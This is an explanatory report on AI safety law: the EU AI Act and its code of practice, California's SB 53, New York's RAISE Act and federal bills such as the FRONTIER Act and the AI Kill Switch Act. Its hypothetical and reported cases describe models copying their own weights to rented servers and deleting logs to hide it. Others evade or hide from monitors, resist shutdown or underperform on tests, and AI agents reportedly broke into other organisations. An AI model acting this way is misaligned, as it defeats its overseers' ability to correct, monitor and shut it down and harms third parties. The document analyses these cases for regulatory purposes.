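Other companies have supported binding rules, as have some that earlier opposed them. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in 2025 and has since drafted its own bill. Engine reports that OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill requiring outside audits from 2028, after opposing similar efforts. Engine lobbies for start-ups, which could be hurt most by rules designed for large firms.

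The usual worry is that a big company supports expensive rules because small rivals can't afford them. The frontier laws partly avoid this by applying only to large developers. A more serious concern is who decides what the rules say. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), but the developer writes the framework. A company can support such a law because complying requires little beyond what it already does. Critics are right to distrust such support, but the remedy would be a stricter safety law rather than less talk of safety.

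A bargain over preemption would do more damage to present concerns. Companies could accept a narrow federal law on frontier models in return for Congress overriding state AI laws generally, including those on hiring and chatbots. People wrongly refused a job would then lose the protection of those state laws as part of a deal on runaway agents.

### Shared remedies and separate staff

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the *Nature* editorial, the philosopher Huw Price asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Bengio, Hinton and others wrote in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* that it was "not a question of either/or". Brauner and Chan went further in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, arguing that addressing current problems could help prevent extinction. Chan had signed the FAccT statement.

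People usually mention audits, incident reports and liability as remedies for both present harms and loss of control, but the two uses overlap less than they appear to. An inspector audits a hiring tool for bias by comparing its decisions across groups of applicants. Auditing a frontier model for loss of control means finding out whether it evades monitoring, which takes different skills and much deeper access. Incident reports have a similar problem. California's 24-hour reporting duty applies when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so a biased loan refusal would never trigger it.

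Liability laws would help both groups most, since the man wrongly arrested and the company whose servers an agent broke into both need someone to sue. Many states introduced bills on liability for harm from AI tools in 2026, but none had become law when Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) came out. Disclosure of training data, which "Stochastic Parrots" called for, could also help both. Authors could learn whether a company had copied their books, and safety researchers could check whether a model had seen the tests they use on it.

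Even under a shared law, someone has to decide which cases staff work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Nobody seems to have measured how regulators divide their time, but Britain offers one clear example. When the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on serious risks, including cyber-attacks and weapons, so concern about crime and national security did at least as much as fear of runaway AI to displace bias as a priority.

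President Trump set back federal work on both present harms and loss of control in January 2025, when he rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. This ended the order's instructions on discrimination and its requirement that developers report safety tests of their most powerful models.

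## What do the laws already passed require?

Now that Biden's executive order has been revoked, the binding rules on loss of control that US developers face come from the European Union and a few US states. These laws require developers to look for severe risks, write down how they handle them and report serious incidents, but mostly let developers decide what counts as safe enough.

### Which models the EU covers

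The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. For most AI systems, its rules depend on what the system is for, so software that sorts job applications faces stricter rules than a spam filter. This works poorly for general-purpose models, since the same model can draft a poem or search a network for weak points. The Act therefore places duties on the developers of these models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

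The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 51* gives two ways for a model to enter this category. The model may have "high impact capabilities", which means that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Or the Commission may decide that it is equivalent to such a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A model is presumed to have high impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

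Engineers use a rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model needs about 1.2 × 10^25 and is over it. The two versions would probably behave much alike, so treating them differently is arbitrary. But a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

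A developer whose model crosses the computing threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists what it must consider, including the number of parameters, the quality of the data and the kinds of input the model accepts. This power matters because developers can get strong results with less computing, for example by training a small model on the answers of a large one. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the threshold covered every frontier model of the time and that it might change. The Commission can change it without a new law.

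### From a recital to a duty

The word "alignment" appears in the Act's preamble, whose numbered paragraphs, called recitals, help courts and officials interpret the law but are not binding. *Recital 110*, in the European Commission's text, lists risks that international discussions have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and the risk that models might copy themselves or train other models. The same sentence also covers weapons, hacking, bias and disinformation.

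The duties themselves are in Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which does not mention control. A developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from developing, selling or using it;
- record serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
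- protect the model and the machines that hold it against attack.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI makes clear that a developer has to test for a model that resists being switched off, which this list alone leaves unclear. Companies can rely on the code only until Europe's standards bodies produce a formal standard. A company that meets such a standard will be legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. The code offers less protection, since its text states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

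### The code, step by step

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned the four duties into a procedure. Its safety and security chapter reflects researchers' worries far more closely than the Act does.

A company training a model to write and run software for days without supervision begins by writing a safety framework, which sets out how it will assess the model and what would make the risk unacceptable. In the framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now. It has to approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. During training, the company runs quick tests at points it has fixed in advance, such as each time training has used a set amount of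 computing power.

The company carries out the full assessment before release, starting with a list of risks. It identifies some of these itself, but according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it must always assess four: loss of control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The code describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment as one possible source, along with deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. The company must write scenarios for each risk. One could describe its model copying itself to a rented server the night before a planned update.

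The company analyses the scenarios using outside information, such as records of past incidents, and tests of the model. The tests must be at least state of the art, and some must be open-ended so that testers can find behaviour nobody thought to look for. Independent evaluators normally have to take part, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, using either a probability or a label such as "moderate".

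Next, the company has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four fixed risks, its framework divides models into measurable tiers, mainly by what they can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The software company might define its top tier as models that can switch off a monitoring program in half of all attempts, and promise never to release such a model without stronger safeguards. It also needs a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. If the risk is too high, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The code applies this rule to further development as well as release, so a company that follows it could have to stop work on a model. But the company chooses the tiers itself, and it also initially decides whether the model has reached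 them.

A company can choose from many kinds of safeguards, such as removing harmful material from training data, monitoring what the model writes, or giving access to a few vetted customers first. Its security has to be good enough to stop ten experienced hackers with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. It also has to protect against insiders. Under the code, these include AI models, since a model might try to take its own weights (the numbers that make it work) out of storage. A company doesn't have to meet the security requirements if its model is weaker than one that anyone can already download.

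The company sends the result to the AI Office in a model report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the office agrees that the company is acting in good faith. In the report, the company justifies its decision to release the model and describes what would make that justification fail. For each relevant test, it includes at least five randomly chosen examples of what the model received and produced, so that officials can look at raw behaviour instead of relying on a score. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions. For the public, a company publishes summaries only where they are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can leave out commercial secrets.

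After release, the company must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not sue them for publishing their findings if they follow its disclosure procedure, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm and runs from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

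- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model that copies out its own weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must file a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The code sets no separate deadline for loss of control. A model that ignored its operators for an afternoon but did no serious damage would count at most as what the code calls a near miss. The company would have to consider whether its risk assessment still held, but might not have to file an incident report.

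### What the Commission can do, and has done

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later. In between, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these talks as the preferred first step, with formal powers for cases they do not resolve.

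According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to test it, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI. However, a recall only takes a model off the European market, and the company could still use it for its own research in an American data centre.

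The office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It has also opened a confidential channel for employees to report wrongdoing.

Formal enforcement began in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of legally binding requests for information. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, a requirement that mostly serves copyright holders. The second group was larger partly because so few companies have duties on systemic risk.

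In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing their replies. Nobody has yet paid a fine under these rules.

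One reason for caution may be that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Article 55, however, covers risks from developing a model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the two companies' cases as a test of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. Some lawyers think it does not. Bloomberg's sources suggest avoiding this problem by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

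### California counts the dead

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote that bill, later introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Its fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

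The law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; engaging in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

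The last of these comes closest of any state definition to addressing misalignment. It does not require anyone to establish what goal the model had. But California counts a model's escape as a catastrophe only if it also hurts a great many people or destroys a great deal of property, whereas the European code treats losing the ability to direct or shut down a model as a risk in itself and sets no number of victims.

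A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This matters because a company may use a powerful model for months before selling it. The developer must send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. With each new model, it must also publish a report on the model's intended uses, its risks and the role of outside evaluators. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish a shorter report but don't need a framework.

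Developers have 15 days to tell the emergency office about a "critical safety incident". They must report imminent danger within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. Loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring also counts, even if nobody is hurt, provided that it significantly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. For example, a company may well have to report a model that deletes its logs during ordinary office work to hide that it has copied itself, but not if researchers set a trap to see whether the model would delete them.

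The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they report a serious danger.

### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the bill defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. California had no such rule. It would have let New York argue in court that a particular release was too dangerous, even if the company's own framework permitted it.

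Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it. The final version, from 2026, drops the rule and largely borrows California's definitions, including the clause on a model evading control. New York kept a shorter deadline for incident reports and higher fines for repeat offenders, and it is setting up an office within its financial regulator to oversee the developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

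| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue needed for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Test models, assess and reduce systemic risk, secure models, report to the AI Office | Publish a framework and follow it, publish model reports, protect whistleblowers | Publish a framework and follow it, publish model reports, file details with the state |
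| Incident reports | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In force | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to undergo annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. The audits address a weakness in the other state laws, which often leave the public with only the company's word that it followed its framework. But a compliance audit is narrower than a safety audit. An auditor could confirm that a developer properly ran every test it had promised without judging whether those tests would catch a model that hid its abilities.

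Somebody also has to decide who is fit to be an auditor, and two Californian bills of 2025 proposed ways to do so. AB 1405 called for a state register of AI auditors, with rules to keep them independent of the companies they examine. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would have had private bodies certify models under state supervision. A certificate would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits by people its model had injured. Companies would therefore have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

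Connecticut has gone less far. Tam describes its rules as focused on internal channels for reporting risks and on whistleblower protection. These could matter more for loss of control than their modest scope suggests, because the staff who work with a model will usually be the first to notice it behaving strangely. But the rules do little if staff don't notice anything wrong.

### Promises a company can be held to

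Each of these laws requires a developer to have a method for handling severe risks, to disclose it, or to protect employees who do. The European code also sets minimum standards for some steps, but the laws specify little about how safe the result must be. A developer doesn't need a regulator's approval to release a model in the EU, California or New York, whereas a drug company has to persuade a regulator that its product is safe and effective before selling it.

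No law requires proof that a model is aligned, and nobody can yet provide it, partly because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave well only during the test. The European code accounts for this problem by counting deliberate underperformance by a model as deception. It also requires the best available methods, which may still be inadequate.

A process law can make a company's own promise enforceable. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to hold back any model that evades monitoring in more than 1 in 100 trials. If it releases a model that does so in 3 in 100, it has broken California law, even if no harm follows. But the company could instead raise its limit to 5 in 100 before the release. It would then have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and the attorney general would have a much harder case.

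European officials can challenge a weak limit, while California's can mainly enforce whatever limit the company sets. The AI Office could ask why 5 in 100 was acceptable, demand access to the model and require further safeguards. If the company appealed, the office would have to defend its judgement in court with no agreed scientific figure to rely on. This difference in powers seems more important than the tenfold gap in computing thresholds, since the largest developers will be above both.

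### Too many rules, or too few?

Companies complain most about having to satisfy several governments at once. In August 2025 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Reporting deadlines are one example of the overlap. A developer might have to report a serious cyberattack by its model within five days in Europe, 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, and each jurisdiction defines an incident differently. Every further state could add another deadline, which is one reason Congress has considered overriding the state laws.

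The reply is that the rules overlap more than critics suggest. New York adopted California's definitions, and a company has to investigate a serious breach anyway, so it can reuse much of that work in each report. The most extensive state duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. These points answer the argument about cost fairly well. They are less convincing on the worry that the rules will diverge, because Illinois has already added a duty that the other states lack. The EU also has no revenue threshold, so a small company with a very large model could face the most demanding European duties, though the code lets it file simpler reports.

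Many safety advocates object that companies judge their own work. In California, the fine for a developer that breaks its promises is at most 0.2% of annual revenue per violation, even for the smallest company subject to the full requirements. A firm that expected a new model to earn billions could treat that as a cost of doing business. The advocates would prefer that the government set a limit, or at least that outside experts have a veto.

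Defenders of the laws answer that legislators can't write a technical standard that scientists have not yet worked out, and that a bad one might entrench today's weak tests. AI Frontiers expected the European code to push companies towards safer practice, but its article appeared two days after the code, too early to observe any effect. The defenders' argument is strongest in the EU, where officials receive the evidence, can act on it, and can impose fines that scale with the size of the company. In California it depends more on outsiders noticing when a company falls short, and they will have limited material because the state exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

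## What has the US federal government done, and what is before Congress?

Congress has not passed a law that requires developers to keep control of their AI systems. Presidents have instead asked companies for promises and issued executive orders, which direct federal agencies but cannot create duties for companies unless an existing law allows it. The bills now before Congress would go further. They differ mainly on who could stop a dangerous model, how much proof that official would need, and whether states such as California could keep their own rules.

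### Orders and promises

President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers to report their safety tests. Much of the other work under the order produced advice. By July 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had written guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models, and Apple had joined the companies making voluntary safety commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. The institute continued under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

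Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, directed the White House science office to recommend a federal law overriding state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Those recommendations became the framework of March 2026. The order also set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president can't cancel a state law alone. The day after the order, the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, pointed out that "only Congress" could establish a framework that preempts state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

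Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, asked AI companies to let the government measure their models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to give it access to the models up to 30 days before wider release, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rejected mandatory licensing, under which a developer would need permission to release a model. The order therefore gives officials no power to hold back a model, even if they learn that it is dangerous.

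That same month, however, the Commerce Department did get a model switched off, by putting export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The suspension lasted nearly three weeks. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous because of what it does by itself.

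### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, eleven weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Trump signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives, one each from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as its signatory, while the Associated Press names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

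Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure that they do not hack into systems unintentionally;
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them too;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive both sets of findings and see that the company fixes any problems.

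The Accord addresses misalignment more directly than the March framework did, but its checks are weak. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common auditor or single test method, so a company can choose an auditor whose methods suit it. The Accord is also voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but a signatory that dismissed its auditor would break no law. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which Congress or regulators might later make compulsory.

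On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. This is bound to confuse people, since some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence, by which they mean systems far more capable than today's.

Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (October 2026). A president can use such a body to coordinate agencies, but it has no authority over companies beyond what Congress has given those agencies.

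The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, does have such authority. On 30 September an official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. The FTC can sue companies that deceive the public, which might give the Accord a little force. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor could be sued for deception, though not for poor safety.

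### Why the administration prefers promises

Trump regards the AI industry as critical to competition with other countries and as a driver of the stock market, the Associated Press reports, and he has encouraged it to police itself. A binding American rule would slow American developers but not Chinese ones. A practical argument against licensing is that officials would have to judge models that even the developers do not fully understand, and a shortage of government testers would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Companies can also make voluntary commitments quickly. Less than three months after the breach, the White House got six rival companies to accept outside auditors, which Congress had not managed to require of any company.

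The argument about speed is good, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations even though both companies had published voluntary safety policies long before 2026. The competition argument also applies to the promises, because a company that fears losing to a rival has a reason to cut short an audit that would delay its next model.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It covered topics from workforce training to cybersecurity, and safety groups attacked it for overriding state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In late July the pair introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER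 Act. (Crowell & Moring date the bill's introduction to June, when the draft came out.) A critic of the draft called the new bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date", in a reaction that Capitol Releases collected.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set three levels of duties for AI developers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer that has also taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past three years must publish and follow a safety framework and pay for an annual compliance audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by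 Commerce.

The spending test covers companies that are still losing money, but the revenue test leaves a gap. A laboratory that raised $3 billion to build superintelligence and planned to sell nothing until it succeeded would have almost no revenue, so it would not need a framework or an auditor. It would still have to report incidents, and the Commerce Department could still order it to stop.

The verifier's job is harder than a compliance auditor's because, at least every six months, it must judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough, not just whether the developer followed its own rules. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of probability and size. If a verifier expects a model to bring $100 billion in benefits and sees a 1% chance of an accident costing $2 trillion, the expected loss is $20 billion and the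 model passes. At 6%, the expected loss is $120 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably tell a 1% risk of loss of control from a 6% risk, and a verifier paid by the developer would find it easier to settle on the lower figure.

The bill's sponsors anticipated some of this. The Commerce Department would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had flagged the problem and the developer ignored it. Fear of losing its licence would be a verifier's main reason to stay honest, because people harmed in a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct.

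Under the bill, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt, which is stricter than California's law. But the bill does not define loss of control, so a developer would have to decide within three days whether, for example, an agent that ignored its instructions for an afternoon had been out of control.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried out the breach. The breach drew attention to the bill but can't have inspired it, because the copy on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the attack.

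The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), as Lieu introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers AI systems trained with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at market prices. It applies only to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off users' access and shut it down. The bill does not require safety tests. If the Department of Homeland Security decided that a "covered incident" had happened, it could order a slowdown or shutdown in proportion to the danger.

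The bill covers four kinds of incident. In the first three, an AI system interferes with a shutdown, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer or operator did not intend. The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill is unusual because this fourth category is almost exactly what researchers mean by misalignment.

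The definition is so wide that it would cover the imagined complaints system that marks complaints "resolved" without solving anything, if that system ran on a large enough model. But the bill's examples make an unintended goal easier to prove, because an investigator could find in the logs that a system had changed its own safety restrictions or obtained its own weights.

Two exclusions matter more. The bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so that researchers can provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without having to report it. Lieu also said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The developer of such a model couldn't obey a shutdown order once thousands of people had copies.

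### What the senators and Anthropic propose

In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were drafting a separate bill with Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block a release it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

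The senators had not published a text by mid-September, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cruz described the catastrophic risks he was working on as biological or nuclear, which might not include an AI agent escaping its developer's control.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill among members of Congress in October. Politico obtained a copy, and Business Today describes its contents. To block a model, the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers, who could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Only the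 Commerce Department could seek to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to do so.

Anthropic has an interest in these terms. The administration banned it from Pentagon contracts in February, and Commerce's controls forced it to suspend its best models in June. A rule that makes officials go to a judge first would protect Anthropic from another such suspension, whether or not it protected the public. The company's history also makes the rule easier to defend, since a government that could shut down a developer without a judge's approval could use that power to punish a critic.

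Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. He said it was more than other leading developers had offered but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The article also accuses Anthropic of contradicting itself, because the draft would override some state laws and the company had said in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The two positions are consistent only if the draft is a strong federal law, which is disputed.

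The figures of $1 billion and 50 casualties come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the dangers a developer must plan for. Such planning requires no evidence that a disaster is near. Anthropic's draft instead uses the figures to define when the government may step in, so officials would have to prove that harm on that scale was close.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
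|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger firms | Firms earning $500 million or more from a system that cost over $100 million to train | Developers of the most advanced models | Frontier developers |
| Who tests | Licensed verifiers, hired by the largest developers | Nobody | Disputed | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay |
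| Who may stop a model | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | The government; how much power it gets is unsettled | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| On what evidence | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident that has already happened | A judgement that the model is unsafe | Foreseeable and imminent danger, on the same scale as the FRONTIER Act |
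| State law | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | No override | Overrides state AI laws | Overrides the same three kinds of rule |

### How a shutdown would work

Suppose an outside evaluator discovers that a company's model has tried three times to copy its weights to a rented server. The company uses the model only for its own research. Nobody has been hurt, but the evaluator believes the next attempt could succeed.

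Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier who concluded that the risk of catastrophe was imminent would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then issue a provisional order to keep the model off for up to 45 days, without a hearing if there was no time for one. The order would bind the company as soon as it was served. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days after that to decide. To keep the model off for longer, the secretary would need a written finding, which would last 90 days and could be renewed on new facts. The company could challenge the finding in court. By default, the order would also cover modified copies of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. Defying the order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke it could go to prison for up to ten years.

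Anthropic's evaluator would have the same 72 hours, but Commerce would then have to convince a judge before it could have the model turned off. That could be quick, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The harder part would be proving that three failed attempts at copying meant imminent danger to more than 50 people, and experts would testify on both sides. Commerce would have to make a similar case under the FRONTIER Act, but the model would already be off.

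The FRONTIER Act may also require less proof than it seems to. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, the chance must exist now even if the disaster itself is far off, though a court might well reject that reading.

The Kill Switch Act would not help on that Friday, because the company does not offer the model to anyone else. The reported Senate power might not help either, because it concerns releases. If the company had been selling the model, Homeland Security could have acted on much less evidence of harm than Commerce would need. A system that hides its actions from a monitor has caused a covered incident even if it does no damage. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within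 60 days, but the request to the department would not suspend the order.

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would each remove other powers the government might use. Under the FRONTIER Act, emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic could have argued that the export controls illegally bypassed the emergency-order process. Commerce would presumably have replied that the controls were meant to protect secrets from foreigners rather than to prevent a catastrophe.

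### Floor or ceiling?

A federal floor is a minimum that states may exceed, and a ceiling is a limit that they may not. If Congress required incident reports within 72 hours, California could require them within 24 under a floor but not under a ceiling.

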